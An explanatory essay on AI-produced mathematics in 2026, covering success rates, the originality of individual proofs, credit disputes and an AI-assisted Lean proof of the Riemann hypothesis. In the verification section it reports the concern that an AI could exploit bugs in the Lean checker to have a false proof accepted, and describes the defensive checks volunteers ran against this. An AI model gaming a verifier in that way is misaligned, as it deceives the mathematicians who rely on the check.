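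A challenge called First Proof, in February 2026, avoided part of this difficulty. Leading specialists contributed ten problems from their own research that they had already solved, but they had not yet published the solutions, so a model could not find them in a paper. At least a couple had been open for years before the specialists solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). An internal OpenAI model attempted all ten. The answers had to be complete proofs in specialized fields, and OpenAI acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. When the organisers set a second batch in June, the best model got six or seven of the ten right, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026).

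About two months later, OpenAI announced proofs for ten open problems whose main results, it said, had seen no progress for at least a decade. Two were Erdős problems about graphs, numbers 146 and 180. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* acknowledged that the company's staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean. It also argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how the result came about. Willison (2026) reported that each solution had cost less than $2,000, but noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

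### Nine percent, six percent or two percent

In October OpenAI said that the model had attempted approximately 4,000 problems, according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The 372 results give a success rate of 9.3 percent, but they include problems that the model solved only in part. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 5.9 percent of those it attempted.

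There is no official figure for how many problems OpenAI tried to get the ten solutions in its August batch. In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, repeated a rumour that it had tried "something like 500 problems", which would be a success rate of 2 percent. Calegari did not know how well informed his source was, and he admitted that the number might appeal to him because it fell within the range he expected. A reader replied that OpenAI was also rumoured to have plenty of unreleased results. If so, the model solved more than ten of the 500, and its success rate was higher than 2 percent.

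The rise from 2 to 5.9 percent between August and October doesn't show that the model became three times as good, even if the rumour is true. OpenAI chose the problems both times, and a batch with more neglected problems would give a higher rate with no change in the model. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A range from 2 to 45 percent suggests that success rates on open problems depend heavily on which problems are chosen. Bloom's deliberately hard set of 68, on which GPT-6 Astra managed 3 percent, is more informative than any of these in one respect, because outsiders can see which problems are in it.

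The failures also raise the cost per result. OpenAI's three-hour estimate is an average over the results it released. The company made almost eleven attempts for each result, so if the unsuccessful ones took about as long, the cost per result rises from $100 to $1,000 to roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months a hard problem can take.

### When failures matter

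Whether it is fair to count some 3,600 failures against a model that solved more than 200 open problems depends on what the successes are supposed to show. It may seem unfair because mathematicians also fail at most of what they try and seldom publish the failures, and nobody thinks less of a theorem because its author spent the previous ten years stuck on something else.

The failures don't matter if the claim is only that AI can do important research mathematics, because one good example is enough to show that. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* uses the mathematician's term "existence proof" for AI's successes up to July 2026.

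The number of failed attempts affects how likely a proof is to be right if it hasn't been checked in Lean. Suppose that a model writes wrong proofs for 3,600 problems and right ones for 400, and that referees miss the mistake in 1 percent of the wrong ones. About 36 wrong proofs would then be accepted along with the 400 right ones. If the model had written only 36 wrong proofs, the expected number accepted would be less than one. A model that fails more often therefore needs a more reliable verifier. Lean removes nearly all of this risk for the results that have a Lean proof, provided that the formal statement matches the claimed result.

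To judge whether a model showed insight, we need to distinguish repeated attempts at one problem from attempts at many different problems. In a search like FunSearch's, with about a million attempts at one problem, each attempt may need very little insight. A single agent with about three hours of computing can make far fewer attempts, although it can still try and drop many approaches. Failures on other problems don't weaken the evidence of insight, because nobody writes a correct 62-page proof by luck, and the proof contains the same ideas whether the model failed on ten other problems or ten thousand.

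Those other failures can show where the model's ability ends. The problems it solved may mostly have been ones where the right techniques already existed but no specialist knew all of them, or it may also have solved some that needed a new concept. A full list of the failed problems would help to decide between these possibilities, since specialists could look for what the solved problems had in common and the unsolved ones lacked. Calegari had made a similar demand in the title of a post on 2 August, "Look at everything that OpenAI failed to prove!"

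The model's success rate is hard to compare with that of humans. The set included only problems that people had not solved, so the human success rate on it was zero. First Proof has the opposite bias, because humans had solved every problem in it. A fair comparison would give mathematicians and models the same problems at the same time, before anyone had tried them, and the mathematicians might need years.

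### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

In an old contest involving elliptic curves, people and models have worked on the same open problem at nearly the same time, and a computer can check their answers. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, with a condition that rules out sharp points and crossings. Number theorists look for its rational points, those whose x and y are both fractions.

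Known rational points on an elliptic curve can be used to find new ones. For example, (3, 5) is a rational point on the curve y² = x³ − 2, and the tangent there meets the curve again at another rational point, (1.29, 0.383). Every rational point on this curve can be produced from (3, 5) by repeatedly drawing tangents and lines through pairs of points, and reflecting points in the horizontal axis. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points of infinite order needed to produce its rational points, so this curve has rank 1. The rational points form a group E(ℚ) ≅ T ⊕ ℤʳ, where T is a finite group and r is the rank.

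Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, so mathematicians look for curves that set new records. In August 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement in 18 years (Quanta Magazine, *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record*, 2024). They built it from a cross section of higher-dimensional objects, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*.

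Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set the next step, rank 30, as a problem for models. A solver must supply the curve's equation and 30 points. A program then checks that each point lies on the curve and that none depends on the others. Epoch AI hoped that a model would need a useful new idea to succeed, since such curves are hard to construct.

On 20 August 2026 a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. Both entries credit Claude, Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell. Bischoff reports that Alpöge and Howell used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, but that both know the field well. The curves are certainly new. It is unclear whether they fulfil Epoch AI's hope, because a list of points proves the rank without showing how anyone found the curve. Claude might have had a new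 idea, or it might have run a known kind of search better than people had.

Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li broke Claude's record in less than two months with a curve of rank at least 32. The record entry *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the curve's equation and points. In a post on the social network Mathstodon on 17 October, theHigherGeometer (2026) described it as the only known example, with a rank of exactly 32 if two standard conjectures hold.

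The change of record holder is only weak evidence of a limit to what models can do. The new entry contains only an equation and a list of points, so it does not show whether the three mathematicians used AI. If they did not, experts still beat a frontier model's result on a problem where answers can be checked easily and reliably, which is where models should have the greatest advantage.

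## Which ideas in the AI proofs were new

Originality is easier to judge in a proof than in a list of points on an elliptic curve, because a proof shows its steps. Specialists split the proof into components and search earlier papers for each one to see which are new. They have done this for several of the 2026 results, and their findings vary a lot from proof to proof.

### How to take a proof apart

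One of OpenAI's ten August results concerns groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is "sofic", which roughly means that simpler groups can approximate it faithfully. OpenAI's model found one that is not. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned until he read the proof as he would read a human's. He and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, both co-written by Andreas Thom of Dresden. The new part was the combination, and Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

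Xie (2026) tried the same thing on a larger scale in *What the Machine Invented*, using 38 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release. For each problem, an AI model read the proof, usually picked out up to three devices that looked important, and searched the literature for similar ones. Each device was then graded as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. The grades are provisional. Xie chose famous problems, the searches were not exhaustive, and "new" means only that the search found no precedent.

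Tracing can make an old idea look new if the search misses the right paper, and Xie lists "rediscovery without citation" among the patterns in the release. It can also miss new ideas if the reader divides a proof too finely, because every Lean proof consists of the same few rules of inference at the smallest scale. Whether a proof seems original therefore depends on how large the components are, and specialists who disagree about a proof have sometimes just divided it differently.

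### 3SUM and shortest paths

The best-documented case involves two textbook problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the standard method takes about n² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had not lowered either exponent, so computer scientists adopted the working assumption that nobody could lower them, and used it to argue that many other problems must also be hard.

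*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that run in n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 time. The new algorithms have no practical use yet, because lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save only about 1 percent of the running time on a list of a million numbers, and the constant factors that this notation leaves out are enormous. The results matter because so much theory relied on the exponents being exactly 2 and 3.

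The algorithm came from Claude. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for the problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. In September Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified and strengthened it, replaced one of Claude's steps with known ones, and derived further consequences.

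Known conversions turn both problems into a question about matrices, which are tables of numbers. Table X is tall and thin, with N rows and D columns, and table Y has D rows and N columns. Their product has N² entries, and the task is to compute a chosen subset of about N²/√D of them. Computing these one at a time takes about N²√D operations. Computing the whole product takes at least N² operations, one for each entry. The published version of Claude's method takes about N²/D^0.063, which is fewer than either.

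| Component | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Multiply small blocks with a clever identity, then repeat inside the blocks | Strassen, 1969 |
| An identity that gives two small matrix products at once | Schönhage, 1981 |
| Repeated use of that identity on long, thin matrices | Coppersmith, 1982 |
| Converting 3SUM and shortest paths into the matrix task | Various papers since 2010 |
| Skipping each branch of the recursion that no wanted entry needs | Claude, 2026 |

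The last row may sound obvious, but it is far from clear in advance that skipping branches saves much, because every wanted entry needs many of them. The saving depends on entries sharing branches. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, make the sharing easy to see. Suppose the wanted entry is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, and take any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Then

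Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂,

where j runs from 1 to 3. This looks like a bad bargain, since it uses seven multiplications to do the work of two. But the x's and y's cancel whatever they are, so one can fill them with material for other entries. The six products inside the sum then go into a common pool where each of them serves k different entries, and k can be as large as one likes. Only the subtracted product is private to its entry.

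Alman and Vassilevska Williams add in a footnote that they had tried approaches like this with a better-known family of identities and had failed. They had the general plan, but not the choice of Schönhage's identity or the argument that it works. That makes the result hard to class as a novel insight in the strict sense, an idea out of reach of known methods used in the usual way. But it is equally hard to call it routine, since two leading specialists who already had the general plan missed it.

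### The zero-free strip

The zeta function starts from the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. Its zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from the predicted number. If no zero has a real part above some number B, the prediction for the count of primes below x is off by at most about x^B. The Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in early October, is that B can be 1/2. Until then, nobody had proved that any fixed B below 1 works. The known zero-free region was thin and narrowed as the imaginary part of s grew.

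OpenAI's October paper proves it for B = 7/8. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes up to x = 10⁸⁰. Ignoring constants, the new result limits the error in estimating this number to around 10⁷⁰, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10⁴⁰.

Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, went through the proof in order to sharpen it. At its core is a single average that the proof evaluates in two ways. In outline, and combining Liu's account with Xie's, it goes like this:

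1. The Möbius function assigns 1, −1 or 0 to each whole number, depending on its prime factors. Sums of these values encode 1/ζ, which blows up wherever ζ is zero. Good enough control of the sums therefore rules out zeros.
2. The proof moves to a larger number system that includes √−3, and attaches to the terms labels that record how numbers behave with respect to sixth powers.
3. Poisson summation, a classical way of trading a sum over numbers for a sum over frequencies, fuses the Möbius values with expressions called Gauss sums. The results are coefficients of a "cubic theta function", and the known symmetries of that function give an upper bound on the average.
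4. Evaluated the other way, the same average has a main term that contains the reciprocal of a function like ζ. A zero too far to the right would contradict the upper bound, provided that the leftover terms are small, and much of the hard work goes into showing that they are.

Balancing the two evaluations gives B = 11/12 − ℓ/4, where ℓ measures how many extra prime factors the proof builds into the average. Setting ℓ = 0 gives the proof's preliminary result, B = 11/12, and ℓ = 1/6 gives B = 7/8. Liu raised ℓ slightly, adjusted other settings with help from AI models, and reached B = 0.874957.

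Most of these components are old, some by several decades. Leech and colleagues report that the paper proves a new sieve (a way of filtering numbers by their prime factors) but presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. They quote one online verdict on its originality, "nothing much", and also Calegari, who considered the theorem a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and one that nobody had expected to see proved before the hypothesis itself. Xie's grade is a combination, leaning towards new.

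These judgments can be reconciled, because "nothing much" seems to describe the individual parts, while Calegari was talking about how much they achieved when combined. There is also some evidence that this way of combining them is a method in its own right rather than a lucky fit. In *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, Ji (2026) rebuilt the argument in a different number system, using fourth powers and published estimates by human authors. The new version is much shorter, but it rules out only zeros with real part above 599/600.

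### The Unique Games proof

In a unique game, each of many variables takes one of k values, say the hours on a clock. Each constraint links two variables so that either one fixes the other, as in "y is three hours later than x". If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find. Pick a value for one variable, follow the constraints outwards, and start again with another value if they clash. The trouble begins when a few constraints have to fail. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that, for large enough k, it is then NP-hard to distinguish games where nearly all the constraints can hold together from games where hardly any can. (NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody has a fast algorithm.)

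Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that if the conjecture is true, doing even slightly better than one of the main approximation techniques is NP-hard for a whole range of optimization problems.

Proofs of this kind translate one hard problem into another, and the translation usually needs an error-correcting code. The code represents each value as a long, redundant string, so a test that reads only a few positions can detect most cheating. The classic choice, the long code, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value. With ten possible values there are 2¹⁰ such questions, so the string has 1,024 bits.

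Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, read OpenAI's proof the day it came out and sent her reactions to Aaronson, her husband. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She called the code "some alien craziness", different from both the long code and the later short code. Xie also grades this component as new. According to Xie, the proof stores each value in a much larger hidden alphabet and then adds noise. The noise almost never changes what an honest decoder reads, but it shows up in the kind of structure that a cheat would have to use. An existing human-proved theorem then applies unchanged, so the new code fits into a framework that people had built.

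Moshkovitz's opinion is worth taking seriously because she knew what others had tried, including results that seemed to rule out certain approaches. But it was a first impression, and she found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. She asked OpenAI's Astra to piece together from scattered claims what the code guarantees. She still suspects that there may be a proof using a more natural code, in which case the strange code would be only one of several ways to prove the result.

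Specialists were still making progress with their own approach, but they had not proved the conjecture. On 11 September, Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, received text messages about a rumour that OpenAI had a proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own. Their September result was about 4-to-1 games, in which up to four values of one variable may go with a single value of the other. These constraints are looser than those in unique games, which makes hardness easier to prove.

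### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to find out whether any setting of n on/off switches satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on". There are 2ⁿ settings to try. Better algorithms had reduced the base from 2 to about 1.31, but the exponent was still proportional to n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would be, a conjecture known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds, if not thousands, of published lower bounds rest on it.

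In October, models from OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI's preprint is dated 17 October and Anthropic's 26 October. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that the two models reached the result independently.

Both proofs count solutions using a tensor network, a graph whose wires each carry a bit, 0 or 1, and whose vertices each assign a number to the bits on their wires. To evaluate, or "contract", the network, you multiply the vertices' numbers for each setting of the wires, then add up the products. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) shows how to encode a formula this way. Each switch becomes a vertex that gives 1 if all its wires carry the same bit and 0 otherwise. Each condition becomes a vertex that gives 1 if the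 bits on its wires satisfy it and 0 otherwise. Each solution then adds 1 to the total, and every other setting adds 0. A formula with the single condition "a or b or c" gives 7, because seven of the eight settings of a, b and c satisfy it.

The usual way to contract a network is to merge vertices one after another. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of wires leaving the merged part, and for typical random formulas that number is proportional to n in any order of merging. OpenAI's theorem reduces the amount of computation to 2^(cn/√(log n)), where c is a constant. This small improvement is enough to refute the hypothesis because the exponent grows more slowly than n.

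Many of the ideas clearly come from earlier work. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) lists, among others, Hermite interpolation (a nineteenth-century way to recover a polynomial from its values and slopes), parity checks from a known family of codes, and sparsification, which reduces a formula with many conditions to formulas with few. Sparsification was already one of the tools complexity theorists had developed for studying the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

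The complexity theorist Ryan Williams could likewise trace most of the parts to earlier work, but he judged one of them radically novel, and the two companies' proofs appear to share it. It is probably the way they contract the network. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that Anthropic's algorithm replaces a network with a sum of other networks, some added and some subtracted. The sum can equal the original network even though none of its terms does, just as the seven products in the 3SUM identity add up to an answer that none of them contains. The algorithm contracts each network in the sum in whatever order is convenient for that network, and repeats the process inside the pieces. OpenAI's sharpest version also contracts networks recursively.

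Two models found this idea in the same month, which suggests that any sufficiently strong system could have found it by then, perhaps because both drew on the same literature. Being found twice doesn't make the idea less new, just as oxygen was still a new discovery even though Scheele and Priestley both produced it within a few years of each other.

People have since found easier proofs. The references in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) include a November paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass subtitled "An elementary refutation of ETH". An elementary proof shows that the tools needed to refute the exponential time hypothesis already existed. It is weaker evidence that anyone would have used them to do so, since specialists had relied on the hypothesis for more than 25 years.

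As with 3SUM, nobody will run these algorithms. Majdoddin estimates that no method of the same general type as Anthropic's can beat existing ones on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The theory built on the hypothesis may also survive in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues propose using an older assumption from 1990 instead, which they prove equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with an exponent as small as n^0.99, or n to any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict that claim, because their exponent, n/√(log n), is larger than any such power once n is large enough.

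### Missing credit

The tracing also showed that some components came from people whom OpenAI had not named. Another of the August results improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University told Howlett that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper of his, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper. Miller called this systematic and said it "points to research misconduct".

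Fournier-Facio's complaint about the sofic groups result was about OpenAI's publicity. He thought that the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute ideas correctly in the paper. The papers of 2016 and 2019 contradict the announcement's claim of a decade without progress. OpenAI responded by changing the wording, and now describes each result as resolving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem.

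Larger results also built on earlier human work. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's model used an approach to the Navier–Stokes problem that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. In November a committee of outside experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues) accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The committee also wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

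Another August proof concerns games in which two players cannot talk to each other but share entangled quantum particles. It addresses how fast their chance of winning every game falls as they play more copies at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recalls that he proved a slow rate of decline in 2016 and always meant to return to prove an exponential one. Unlike some researchers whose work a model extended, he was gratified that the new proof begins where his paper stopped. It gets further with techniques that he thinks are "probably known, in some collective fashion, to operator theorists and functional analysts".

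Humans can also get credit for an AI's idea. Karingula and Lovett attribute the central idea of the 3SUM algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who state in their abstract that Claude discovered the algorithm. Karingula and Lovett were probably following the convention of crediting a paper's authors, but a reader who sees only their paper will think that two humans had the idea.

Missing citations mislead readers, who naturally assume that an uncited idea belongs to the author. Miller's argument had been in print for ten years, so the model may well have absorbed it in training, or it may have worked the argument out again. The finished proof would look the same in both cases. Either way the idea was not new, and the people who publish the proof are the ones who can check whether its ideas have appeared before.

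### Is recombination a kind of insight?

Howlett concludes from the August results that the model succeeds through superhuman patience in assembling pieces of the literature, and that it has shown no ability to make a profound intellectual leap. The sofic groups proof fits that description well, and the zero-free strip proof fits it fairly well.

If combining known ideas does not count as insight, though, neither does much of celebrated human mathematics. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on Gerhard Frey's link between the theorem and elliptic curves, Kenneth Ribet's proof that the link holds, and Barry Mazur's theory of how certain algebraic objects deform. Wiles added important ideas of his own, but choosing what to combine was a large part of the achievement. Thom co-wrote both papers behind the sofic groups proof, yet seven years after the second appeared, nobody had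 combined them.

The word "patience" is also misleading because it suggests that the model tries combinations until one works, when it could test only a small fraction of them. A field with 10,000 known lemmas has about 50 million pairs of them. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical October result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Even if the model could test a pair in 1,000 tokens, which is generous, it would get through at most 20,000 pairs, or 0.04 percent of the total. It must have had some way of telling which pairs were promising. Boden thought in 2009 that recognizing promising combinations would be the hardest part of combination for a machine.

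The sceptical view still has some merit. OpenAI's model failed on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems it attempted, so some of its successes may have come from trying the first plausible pairing of ideas and getting lucky. Yuen's remark about collective knowledge suggests another explanation. If operator theorists know one half of an argument and quantum computer scientists know the other, a system that has read both literatures has an advantage that has little to do with depth of thought. Such a system can be enormously useful to mathematics even if a group of people who had read enough could have done the same work.

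The code in the Unique Games proof and the shared component of the two Exponential Time Hypothesis proofs are harder to explain in this way, because specialists have not yet found their sources, though a precedent may exist in an obscure paper. Even if none is found, sceptics can reserve "insight" for ideas that reorganize a whole field, which is close to what Boden meant by transformation. None of the 38 proofs that Xie examined contains an idea comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that changed how mathematicians think about large areas of geometry and number theory. Nearly all working mathematicians also fall short of that standard.

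Some of the smaller ideas have already been useful outside the papers they came from. Xie combined a lemma from an October paper about circuits with three layers of logic gates with classical techniques to obtain a new lower bound on the size of circuits with any fixed number of layers, provided there are at least three.

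## The Riemann hypothesis and a proof too long to read

In October, OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is the stronger claim that all the function's zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had produced with Claude. The proof was correct, but no one, including him, could explain it from beginning to end.

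In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) states a version of the hypothesis without the zeta function. If each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others, there would be about 78,630 primes up to a million. The true count is 78,498, about 130 fewer. The hypothesis is that this difference never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a million.

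*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". The proof removes the "if" from all of them. The choice of problem also matters because, after the October release, one could still suspect that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to suit it. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks this suspicion no longer holds, because the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance.

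### Seventeen million lines of code

Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The archive also proves the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

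There was no paper. Alpöge wrote in the note that a prose version had passed 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate. Three days later he called that number a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he had stretched the text for fun and that the real length was 60,000 pages. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would still take more than eight years.

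The main worry with a Lean proof is usually whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. In this case, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists had vetted, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

The checking program could also be at fault. Aaronson notes that bugs in Lean have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such a bug. The volunteers therefore exported the proof to an inert file, out of reach of any malicious code in the archive, and ran it through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary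 set theory is sound. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo that covered all 1,484,729 declarations the main theorems depend on and found no errors.

The Lean and Mathlib communities announced their "full confidence" in the proof one day after its release. Nobody can check a long human-written proof that fast. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models. It is not yet known whether Masullo can repair them.

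### From Stepanov's method to the primes

Alpöge's note describes the argument only in fragments, but it does name a precursor, Sergei Stepanov's method. In 1969 Stepanov found an elementary way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. In that setting, the hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have. Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions.

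When a polynomial is zero ten times over at a point, its first nine derivatives are zero there too. It is hard to find an equivalent for whole numbers, because nobody has a good way to differentiate them. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion, which was to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand.

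*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps how the proof gets from there to the zeros. It concerns sums like

Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1), over all n up to y,

where Λ(n) is ln p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. For y = 10 this sum is 9.11. A smooth formula, y ln y − 1.577y + ln 2π, predicts 9.09. The gap between the sum and the formula consists almost entirely of waves, one for each zero of the zeta function, and a zero with real part β makes a wave whose height grows like y^β. In outline, the proof then has three steps.

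1. The theta lifts, together with a great deal of other machinery, show that certain combinations of these gaps stay below roughly √y throughout some stretches of numbers. Each stretch runs from Y to Y^1.5, and Y can be as large as one likes.
2. Suppose there were a zero with real part 0.6. Somewhere in such a stretch its wave would rise to about y^0.6. At y = 10⁴⁰ that is 10²⁴, ten thousand times more than step 1 allows. So there is no such zero, and the same argument excludes any other zero to the right of 1/2.
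3. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2. A zero at 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, so there are none to the left either.

Like Stepanov's method, step 1 gives only an upper limit. That is enough, because a wave that sinks far below zero must also rise far above it. Steps 2 and 3 are standard analysis, and nearly all the difficulty is in step 1.

### Alpöge's part and Claude's

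The timeline in the note runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with OpenAI's October release, where Alpöge, a mathematician at another company, recognised an argument by OpenAI's model as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He followed up this clue with a different model.

Alpöge says he was combining two ideas, one of them itself new, in a simplified setting, and that he steered the work towards the right analogue for the primes. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says he had little mastery of some of the later mathematics, and that where Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing a machine-written summary.

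Nearly everything known about who did what comes from this account. Alpöge works for Anthropic and released the proof the day after the company's stock-market debut, so he had an obvious motive to give Claude generous credit, though he rejects the cynical reading of the timing. He also plays down his own achievement, which is unusual for someone who has just settled the most famous problem in their field.

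Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process over months. An earlier failure by Claude gives this weak support. Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and reported in August that the attempt had failed, although it produced a better bound on a related question. But between August and November the available models may have improved, and OpenAI published the argument that gave Alpöge his clue. Nobody has shown that a model given the same clue and much more computing would have failed.

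Still, Alpöge contributed a good plan, whereas in the October release OpenAI's staff mostly chose a problem and sent one prompt. If his account is roughly right, the result is best described as a joint discovery in which he supplied the direction and Claude supplied nearly all of the technical work and at least one idea he did not expect.

### Is a proof enough?

In 1993 the mathematician Ronald Graham told Scientific American that it would be very discouraging if a computer confirmed the Riemann hypothesis with a proof that people could not understand. Something close to that happened in November 2026, and mathematicians disagree about how discouraging it is.

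William Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) makes the classic case for valuing understanding. Thurston, a Fields medallist, thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only part of the answer. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. The proof was controversial. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to know why four colours are enough, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

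Thurston's other evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years most people had left the field. His papers were hard to learn from, and mathematicians advised one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he worked much harder to give others the background to take part, and that field grew. So proving many correct theorems can leave a subject with fewer people who understand it, even when a human proves them.

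The mathematician David Bessis, who wrote *Mathematica*, argues that mathematicians use formal proofs to correct and retrain their intuition until what once looked impossible looks obvious. A proof that nobody reads cannot retrain anyone's intuition. A 2026 declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, also argued for the importance of understanding. Brian Conrad made the same complaint about Alpöge, telling The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

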